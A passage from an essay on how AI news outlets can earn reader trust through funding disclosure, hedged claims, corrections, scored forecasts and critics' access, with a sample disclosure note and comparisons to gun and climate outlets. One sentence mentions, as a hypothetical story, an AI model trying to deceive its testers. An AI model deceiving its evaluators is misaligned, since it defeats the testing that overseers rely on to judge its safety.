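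An outlet that discloses late risks looking dishonest as well as biased. Suppose a reader thinks that 10% of funding ties affect the story, and that outlets disclose only 50% of those ties but 90% of the rest. If the outlet discloses a tie at the start, her estimate that it affected the story falls from 10% to about 6%, by Bayes' rule. If the outlet says nothing and a rival reveals the tie, her estimate rises to about 36%, because she thinks outlets hide 50% of the ties that affect the story and only 10% of the others. If she thinks newsrooms just forget to disclose, and forget both kinds equally often, her estimate stays at 10%.

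No published experiment seems to have compared early and late disclosure on the same news story, so we don't know how much trust an outlet loses by being found out. In Zhang's study of Nature, the Trump supporters who lost the most trust were those who had not expected an endorsement. This hints that surprise adds to the loss, but Nature had published its endorsement openly. Cain also cites research in which managers who volunteered bad news about future earnings seemed more credible, at least for a while. A newsroom that discloses an awkward grant before anyone asks might benefit in the same way.

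Cases such as NBC's show that opponents can easily make a story out of a tie the outlet didn't disclose, but they don't show how many readers changed their minds. If the outlet waits to disclose, its critic will also describe the tie first and choose the words.

### What the codes ask for

Codes of practice share the rule that donors shouldn't control stories, but they differ on where newsrooms should tell readers about their funding. New York University's Ethics and Journalism Initiative gives its advice in *Ethically Navigating Editorial Relationships with Newsroom Donors*. The American Press Institute, which supports news organisations, has published principles for nonprofit newsrooms and their funders. The Poynter Institute, a journalism school that also publishes news, sets out its rules in *Codes of Ethics and Conduct*.

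| | Ethics and Journalism Initiative | American Press Institute | Poynter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where readers learn about funding | At the bottom of every article, with the independence policy | In public donor information and in notices on funded projects | In or just below the header image of funded sections |
| When a story mentions a donor | Identify it as a donor in the story | No specific rule | Disclose relevant relationships |
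| Limits on donors | Take complaints to the publisher or top editor, not the reporter | No review before publication and no agreed conclusions | No control over editorial content |

The weakest part of New York University's advice is to put the disclosure at the bottom of the article. Fewer McClatchy readers remembered the box there than in the other position. The difference was small enough to be chance, but there is no evidence in favour of the bottom. The university's rules for handling complaints are more useful, because a reporter who never hears that a donor is unhappy can't soften a story to please him.

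None of the three asks newsrooms to put the size of the grant or the donor's position beside the article. An older Pew Research Center study shows why the donor's position matters. One network of news sites named its major donors but did not describe them, so readers had to search the web to learn what those donors stood for.

Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders* describes Poynter's newest guidance, a free toolkit released in November 2026 with a policy that foundations can adapt and examples of difficult situations. The toolkit deals with the ties that a foundation's board, staff and donors may have to organisations its grantees cover. A newsroom can't disclose these ties if the funder never mentions them. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic is one such tie.

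Most funders leave disclosure to the newsroom. In a survey by the American Press Institute, eight in ten foundations published their grants, but few required recipients to disclose them in any particular way. The institute also found that two thirds of the nonprofit outlets that had covered a funder mentioned the relationship in those stories. In NORC's 2023 survey the figure was 71%, so disclosure doesn't seem to have become much more common.

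Thresholds for naming donors also differ. Poynter's *Top Funding Sources* lists donors of $50,000 or more, five times Tarbell's threshold. Any threshold gives a donor who wants privacy a reason to stay below it. Cain's dissertation suggests that people will go to some expense to avoid the conditions that trigger a disclosure. A newsroom could reduce this problem by naming any donor who has a stake in a story, whatever the size of the donation.

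Individual writers can follow the same rules more easily. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, publicly lists his sources of income and the companies that sponsor his work. He also promises that if anyone ever pays him to write about a topic, he will say so in the post.

### A model disclosure

Imagine that a small AI news site reports that a new model from a company called Northgate failed several safety tests. An independent laboratory, Pellworth, ran the tests. One of the site's donors, the Harrow Fund, also supports Pellworth. This note could go directly under the headline:

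> The Harrow Fund gave us $400,000 this year, about a third of our budget. It also funds Pellworth, which ran the safety tests in this story, and it wants governments to license AI models. Nobody at Harrow suggested this story or saw it before publication. Our editors think advanced AI may pose serious risks. We publish a list of all our funders and our rules for dealing with them.

The share of the budget is included because $400,000 means little by itself. A national broadcaster could lose that much and carry on, but this site would probably have to lay off reporters.

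The sentence about Pellworth is the most useful one. A vaguer note, such as "Harrow supports our coverage of AI", would be true but leave out that the same donor had paid for both the tests and the article about them. A reader who knows this still can't calculate how much to discount the story, just as the coin-jar estimators couldn't. But she knows to look for Northgate's reply, or for a laboratory without Harrow's money that has repeated the tests.

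From Harrow's policy on licensing, she can infer which way any influence would probably run. The statement about control is specific enough that a single email from Harrow suggesting the story would disprove it. The claim "We have complete editorial independence" is much harder to check. If Harrow had suggested the story, the editors should say so in the note and explain why they agreed to run it.

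The disclosure note should include the editors' own view because the firewall between funders and editors doesn't affect it, and they might have chosen this story even without a grant. The note's wording is deliberately mild because readers tend to react worse to a contested policy position than to a general concern. This wording would be misleading if the site also campaigned for AI licensing.

The link keeps the note short. The linked page can explain why the site takes grants. Sample wording from Trusting News does this by describing the decline in advertising revenue. The page can also include the site's conflict of interest policy. Such policies are usually internal, but the Institute for Nonprofit News recommends that its members consider publishing theirs.

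The note should be ordinary text rather than a grey box or an icon. A McClatchy manager told Nieman Lab that readers skim over anything outside the body of a story, especially if it could pass for an advertisement. The article should also repeat the connection where the laboratory first appears, with a phrase such as "Pellworth, which shares a funder with this site", so that someone who sees only a screenshot of that paragraph still learns about it. A podcast host can read the note aloud before the item.

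If the editors discover the connection after publication, they should add the same note in the same place, with the date and the reason: "We added this note on 12 May, after Northgate told us that Harrow also funds Pellworth." They should also send the note to newsletter subscribers, because they are unlikely to open the article again.

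## How an outlet with a stated view can earn belief

Readers can learn from a disclosure note who paid for a story, but not how often the newsroom gets its stories right. To learn that, they have to follow many reports and find out which ones were correct. Until then, they tend to judge an outlet by whether its reports sound right to them, which rewards it for agreeing with them.

### Why outlets tell readers what they expect to hear

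In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source loses credibility when it makes a claim that its audience finds unlikely. *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, examines how outlets would behave if they knew this. In its model, excellent outlets always know the truth and report it, while ordinary outlets have evidence that is often right and choose what to report. Readers can't tell the two apart, and every outlet wants to be thought excellent.

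Suppose a worried subscriber thinks there is an 80% chance that a new AI model is dangerous and a 50% chance that her newsletter is excellent. An excellent newsletter, meaning one that is always right, would report danger 80% of the time. An ordinary newsletter that honestly reports evidence that is right 70% of the time would report danger 62% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an alarming report should raise her belief that the newsletter is excellent to 56%, and a reassuring one should lower it to 34%.

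Now suppose the newsletter is in fact ordinary, and its evidence makes the editors 70% sure that the model is safe. If the truth comes out, a correct report will raise the subscriber's belief in the newsletter to 59%, and a wrong one will reduce it to zero, since excellent outlets never make mistakes. The table shows how likely she will then think it is that the newsletter is excellent:

| The newsletter's report | If the truth never comes out | On average, if the truth comes out |
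|---|---|---|
| Safe, as its evidence suggests | 34% | 41% |
| Dangerous, as she expects | 56% | 18% |

With these numbers, honesty is better for the newsletter's reputation only if the chance of a later check is above about 48%. The editors can be tempted to misreport even without a political motive or a donor, and even though the subscriber has reasoned correctly. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that this kind of bias can leave everyone worse off, including the readers the outlet is trying to please. They also find that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce it, because a rival's report can expose a false one.

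A donor can have the same effect as the subscriber. A donor who already thinks AI is dangerous may sincerely find alarming journalism more accurate and renew the grants of newsrooms that produce it. A firewall wouldn't prevent this, because the donor can still read the published articles.

AI claims vary enormously in how likely they are to be checked. A newsroom that invented details of the Hugging Face breach could expect to be caught within months, and a prediction about what models will be able to do next year takes only a little longer to check. But an outlet with worried readers can raise its estimate of the chance of human extinction with almost no risk to its reputation. A successful warning may also look like a false alarm, because if an article leads a company to fix a dangerous flaw, the accident never happens.

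### Publishing findings that cut against the outlet's view

Research on unexpected positions suggests that an outlet worried about AI can gain credibility by reporting that a feared danger turned out to be small. But that research mostly concerns people who are undecided or on the other side.

Readers who share the outlet's view may react badly to corrections. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* describes two experiments in Chile with 1,472 people. Political fact-checks corrected participants' mistaken beliefs, but also made them trust news less and see the media as more biased, especially when the false claim favoured their own side. A newsletter that debunks an exaggerated story about AI may lose trust among subscribers who believed the story.

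The practice is easy to fake, because an outlet could run a cheerful story about AI in hospitals every month and never publish a result that weakened its case. The reassuring findings that matter are about dangers the outlet has warned of. The outlet could make these findings harder to avoid by announcing a test in advance, stating which result would count as reassuring, and promising to publish either way. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers would trust an outlet more for doing this, but the promise would at least let them notice if a story was missing.

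### Answering objections

A writer can ignore the objections to an argument, mention them, or mention them and answer them. Averaged over all the research, the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided message makes no difference to persuasion. O’Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don’t Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, combined 107 comparisons with 20,111 participants and found a correlation of −0.002. That average conceals a difference between the two kinds of two-sided message, which O'Keefe had described in a 1999 meta-analysis. For subjects other than advertising, he found:

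| Compared with a one-sided message | Credibility | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions objections and answers them | Higher | Higher |
| Mentions objections without answering them | No clear difference | Lower |

*Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) found the same order of persuasiveness in an experiment with 17 messages. *The credibility of refutation in two-sided anti-drug messages* reports an experiment in which 853 adolescents read warnings about binge drinking and marijuana. Messages that answered objections were also more credible than those that merely mentioned them, but the effect depended on the type of argument and on how mixed people's feelings about the subject were.

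A newsroom shouldn't expect much from a two-sided message in any single article. O'Keefe and Hoeken estimate that the next study comparing two-sided and one-sided messages could plausibly find the two-sided one anywhere from about 0.58 standard deviations less persuasive to 0.57 more. Accounting for the type of message or audience seldom narrowed such ranges enough to be sure whether an effect would be positive or negative. Only two of the 30 choices they reviewed were reliably better than the alternative: a sales trick that confuses people before making the offer, and including more evidence, which raised persuasion by roughly 0.46 standard deviations on average.

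Some objections have no good answer. Suppose an outlet reports that a model tried to deceive its testers, and a critic replies that the testers had practically instructed it to. If nobody has repeated the test with different instructions, an honest reporter has to report the objection without rebutting it. Going by O'Keefe's results, the article will probably persuade fewer people than one that omits the objection, but be no less credible. A newsroom that wants readers to still believe it next year can accept that loss of persuasion, though a campaign might not.

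An outlet can make an article look two-sided by choosing weak objections and refuting them. The simplest protection is to quote the strongest critic directly, or to ask that critic whether a summary is fair. This takes time, and it sometimes shows that the story is weaker than the reporter thought.

### Saying how uncertain a claim is

Admitting uncertainty might make an outlet seem more honest but less knowledgeable. Friederike Hendriks, Dorothe Kienhues and Rainer Bromme found that when an expert blogger admitted a study's flaws, readers thought the blogger less expert but more honest and well-meaning.

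Experts sometimes persuade better when they sound unsure. In experiments with restaurant reviews, Uma Karmarkar and Zakary Tormala (2010) found that a professional critic was more persuasive when he expressed some uncertainty, while an amateur did better by sounding certain. Readers were surprised to see an expert hesitate, so they paid more attention to the review. Attention helps only if the arguments are good, and choosing a restaurant is very different from judging claims about AI.

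Studies usually find that communicating uncertainty has no effect on trust in the source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies, 23 of which had found no effect. Most of them used invented sources, so those studies can't show how trust changes for an outlet that readers know.

How a source expresses uncertainty seems to matter more than whether it does. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 10,519 people in which giving a range for a COVID-19 statistic slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. Saying only that the number could be higher or lower did reduce trust in the source, according to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*.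 Transformer's "non-negligible chance" is closer to this vaguer wording. A range such as "between 1% and 20%" would be clearer, but the editors say they don't know the odds, and a range might suggest they had calculated them.

The reason for the uncertainty also affects credibility. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles. Describing gaps in knowledge raised credibility very slightly (by 0.09 standard deviations), while describing disagreement among experts lowered it (by 0.12). An outlet that covers AI risk has to report much disagreement, so it may lose a little credibility by describing the field accurately. It can also ask researchers about the weaknesses of their own work. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites an experiment in which readers found both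 scientists and journalists more trustworthy when a news story included more caveats from the scientists who did the research.

Admitting uncertainty can make sceptics trust a claim more and supporters trust it less. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this. In the first, about 600 Americans rated how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were, then read either that the vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face, or that they were not. Half of the statements admitted uncertainty and gave a reason for it. Admitting uncertainty increased participants' trust in a statement and its source when the statement contradicted what they already believed. When the statement agreed with their beliefs, admitting uncertainty reduced their trust in it. The second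 experiment, with 1,001 people and statements about extreme weather, showed the same pattern.

The researchers suggest that expressing uncertainty moves an unwelcome statement closer to what the reader already thinks and a welcome one further away. If so, an AI sceptic should trust a warning more when its author admits doubts, and a worried subscriber should trust it less. An outlet that wants both kinds of reader would then lose some trust with one of them whether or not it admits doubts. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model suggests that the outlet will be tempted to sound more certain, because it already has the worried subscribers.

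The best reason to admit uncertainty is that the evidence may change. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants read a health authority's statement and then learned that it was wrong. The authority lost less trust if it had explained its uncertainty at the start. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a trial with news about COVID-19 vaccines, in which people learned that a vaccine was less effective than a government representative had announced. Trust in the representative generally fell, but less if the first announcement had expressed uncertainty. The trial's own report, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, concludes that unwarranted certainty can help at first but do damage later.

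Hedging is also a way to avoid ever being wrong. If a newsletter writes "could" in every headline, readers learn that it is uncertain but not how uncertain. Readers can check whether the wording varies. If an outlet calls some dangers likely, others unlikely and a few nearly certain, they can compare those judgments with what happens.

### Corrections that readers will see

Readers say they value outlets that admit mistakes, but a retraction still lowers their trust. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, showed 2,862 Americans an imitation Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for the terrorist group ISIS. The CBC and the New York Times had both retracted actual news stories about this man. Some participants then saw the CBC's retraction, some saw a critic questioning the story, some saw both, and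 a control group saw neither.

| What participants saw | Gain in accuracy of belief (four-point scale) | Change in trust in the CBC (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction only | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Critic only | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction, then critic | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Critic, then retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The retraction cut the share of people who thought the claim at least somewhat accurate from 63% to 19%. Measured in standard deviations, the gain in accuracy was more than seven times the loss of trust. An outlet that cares about what its readers believe should find it easy to choose a retraction. Staying silent would be better only for protecting its reputation, since answering the critic with a retraction lowered trust in the CBC by a further 0.08 points. Retracting before the critic spoke didn't measurably reduce the damage.

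Participants saw only one mistake by the CBC, a broadcaster few Americans know well. They had no chance to learn over several years that it usually corrects its errors, or that a rival doesn't. The experiment therefore didn't test whether corrections build trust in the long run, though the idea is plausible. A full retraction is also much more serious than most corrections.

Readers can reasonably lose some trust in an outlet after a retraction, because it shows that the outlet made a serious error. But readers who judge outlets by their number of corrections can easily prefer the worse one. Suppose one newsroom makes 20 errors a year and corrects 18 of them, while another makes 60 and corrects six. The first publishes three times as many corrections but leaves only two errors uncorrected, compared with 54 at the second.

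An outlet could fake openness by promptly correcting misspelt names while quietly rewriting a false headline, or by putting serious corrections where few readers will see them. Transformer promises to repeat corrections of significant newsletter errors in a later edition, so the corrections reach many of the people who read the mistakes. An outsider could test such promises by reporting known errors to several newsrooms and recording what each one does.

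### Forecasts with dates and scores

A dated forecast commits an outlet to a check. "AI may soon threaten power grids" can never be wrong, but "there is a 30% chance that an AI-assisted attack will cut power to 100,000 people before the end of 2027" can be scored. The usual method is the Brier score:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

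Scores can show how large an outlet's bias is, which its stated view can't. Suppose an outlet gives 20 separate dangers a 70% chance each. About 14 should happen. If only ten or fewer do, either the outlet exaggerates or it has had the kind of bad luck that would occur about 5% of the time. (Dangers with a common cause would need a larger sample, because they tend to happen or fail to happen together.)

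The case for this practice rests on reasoning rather than on experiments with readers. It also has drawbacks. Opponents will quote the outlet's failed forecasts, and reporters will spend time defining outcomes that they could have spent on stories. An outlet can also build a misleadingly good record from easy forecasts, such as a 99% chance that OpenAI will release another model next year. A score is therefore informative only when compared with other people's scores on the same questions, ideally chosen by an outsider, and only if the outlet keeps its failed forecasts online.

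An editor's good record on near-term AI questions, such as cyberattacks and new laws, is also only limited evidence of good judgment about whether superintelligence would kill everyone. Sceptics could accept the record and still reject the larger claim.

### Separate opinion pages and space for critics

Separating news from opinion should let a reader who dislikes the policies an editor supports trust the reporting anyway. The evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from the exploratory results on Dr. Spence's policy advice. Labels alone may not help much. In a Center for Media Engagement test, labels such as "opinion" and "analysis" did not increase trust by themselves.

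Transformer publishes opinion articles by outsiders, including company representatives. It says that it always discloses their affiliations and never accepts payment for the articles. This lets critics reach readers who would not otherwise hear from them and expose mistakes much as a rival newspaper can. But the newsroom may lose the goodwill of supporters who think it is spreading industry propaganda.

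Neither practice affects which news stories an outlet chooses to cover. An outlet could run a critic's column every week while its reporters covered nothing but dangers, or it could invite only critics who argue badly. Letting a critic propose a story for the news desk to investigate would be a more demanding test. No experiment seems to have measured how either kind of access affects an outlet's credibility.

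### Three outlets with a longer record

Single-issue outlets covering guns or climate have faced the same suspicions for more than a decade. The Trace covers gun violence in the United States, Carbon Brief covers climate science and policy from Britain, and Inside Climate News is an American nonprofit.

| | The Trace | Carbon Brief | Inside Climate News |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it declares | Gun violence is an epidemic, and the public lacks information about it | It aims to improve understanding of climate change and the response to it | Climate change is the biggest crisis facing the planet, and its reporting is nonpartisan |
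| Who pays | Foundations and donors; the gun-control group Everytown was an early funder | Mainly the European Climate Foundation | Foundations, including the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, and individual donors |
| Recognition | Joint investigations with outlets such as The New Yorker | An award for best specialist news site in 2017 | A Pulitzer Prize in 2013 |
| Who rejects it | The National Rifle Association (NRA) and other gun-rights advocates | Climate sceptics who object to its funding | ExxonMobil and oil-industry groups, among others |

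The Trace's early funding from Everytown, which campaigns for gun laws, was a more direct conflict of interest than most in AI reporting. Yet one of its biggest stories later faced an unusually demanding check. In 2019 The Trace and The New Yorker reported on self-dealing at the NRA. New York's attorney general sued the NRA the following year, and in 2024 a jury found that its longtime leader, Wayne LaPierre, had misspent millions of dollars of NRA money. The jury heard evidence from both sides on much the same subject as the article, though it was not judging the article itself.

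Inside Climate News had a similar dispute over its 2015 series on what Exxon's scientists had known about global warming. The company accused its critics of cherry-picking and pointed to the Rockefeller money. Inside Climate News had published many of the internal documents, so readers could judge the quotations for themselves, though they still depended on the reporters' selection of documents.

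The Pulitzer shows that other journalists admired Inside Climate News's work, but it is little evidence of whether an oil worker in Texas believes the reporting. A reader who distrusts the press may also distrust its prizes. Citations by universities and large newspapers have the same limitation. A researcher would have to ask gun owners whether they find The Trace credible.

A reader who distrusts The Trace or Carbon Brief can look up many of the underlying figures elsewhere, which gives these outlets an advantage that AI reporters lack. Governments count gun deaths every year, and scientists have measured global temperatures for well over a century.
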